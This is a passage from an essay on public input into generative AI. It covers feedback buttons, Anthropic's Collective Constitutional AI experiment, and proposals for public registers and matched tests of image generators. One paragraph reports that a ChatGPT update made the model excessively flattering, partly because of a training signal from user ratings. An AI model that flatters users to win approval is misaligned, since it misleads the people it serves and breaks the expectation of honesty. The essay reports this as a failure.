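The feedback buttons in AI products avoid this problem because they collect data that can go straight into training. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found the tools were often hard to locate, used unclear terms and were designed with little regard for what users would gain from responding. The paper also cites research that found ChatGPT's feedback tool encouraged quick comments on performance and discouraged collective input.

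Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons affect products. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and that a training signal based partly on those ratings had contributed. Few users are likely to have meant to ask for flattery. A thumbs-down on a picture of an Egyptian among pyramids is also ambiguous, since the user might have disliked the stereotype, the lighting or another detail.

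### A language model trained on the public's rules

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, carried out a more rigorous test with a language model in 2023. For the project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements online and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's suggestions. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support and turned them into a list of principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the list Anthropic had written for Claude.

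The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. In this method, a model rates possible answers against its principles, and those ratings guide its further training. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories on a standard test.

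Studies of image generators have lacked this kind of comparison. Both models had the same developer and the same kind of training, so their different principles most likely caused the difference in bias. The result is still limited to one country and one way of asking the public, and the researchers made many choices in turning votes into principles. Selecting for broad support could also exclude something that matters a great deal to a small group.

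Anthropic did not release the experimental model as a product, but in March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to those used to train Claude 3. This is a small result from so many votes, but people can trace it from a public process to a named product. To show that the principle changed Claude's answers, Anthropic would have had to compare Claude 3 with a version trained without it.

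An image generator cannot follow written principles in quite the same way, but a developer could similarly compare a version trained on a community's picture library with one trained on pictures its staff chose.

### What a company could publish

Much of the uncertainty would disappear if companies kept a public record of what communities had asked for. Each entry would give the request, who made it, the company's decision and the reason for it. If the company agreed, the entry would also name the release that included the change. Refusals are as important to record as approvals, because a company that published only the requests it had granted would appear to grant them all. The cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of the algorithms they use, with ways for residents to comment.

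Mushkani proposes a similar minimum record for any project that claims to be participatory. It would state which groups took part and at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. Companies may object that such records would reveal trade secrets or expose participants to abuse. They could protect individuals by naming only organisations, and a request for a safer stool reveals very little about how a model works.

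The record would also need matched tests. Before a release, the developer would save pictures from the old version, since outsiders often can't use it once the company has replaced it. Afterwards, the developer would send the same prompts to the new version. The wording has to stay the same because generators are sensitive to it. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men varied more between wordings in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in any of the earlier models. Some prompts should stay secret until after the release so that engineers can't tune the generator to them.

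Microsoft could do part of this now by publishing the defect rates from its internal review of 662 prompts, saying which generator the review used, and running the prompts again on the current Bing Image Creator. Outsiders could then see whether the conditions Microsoft worked on had improved more than the others.

The tests would have to be repeated on each new model, because otherwise a company that replaces its generator every few months could lose an earlier correction without noticing.
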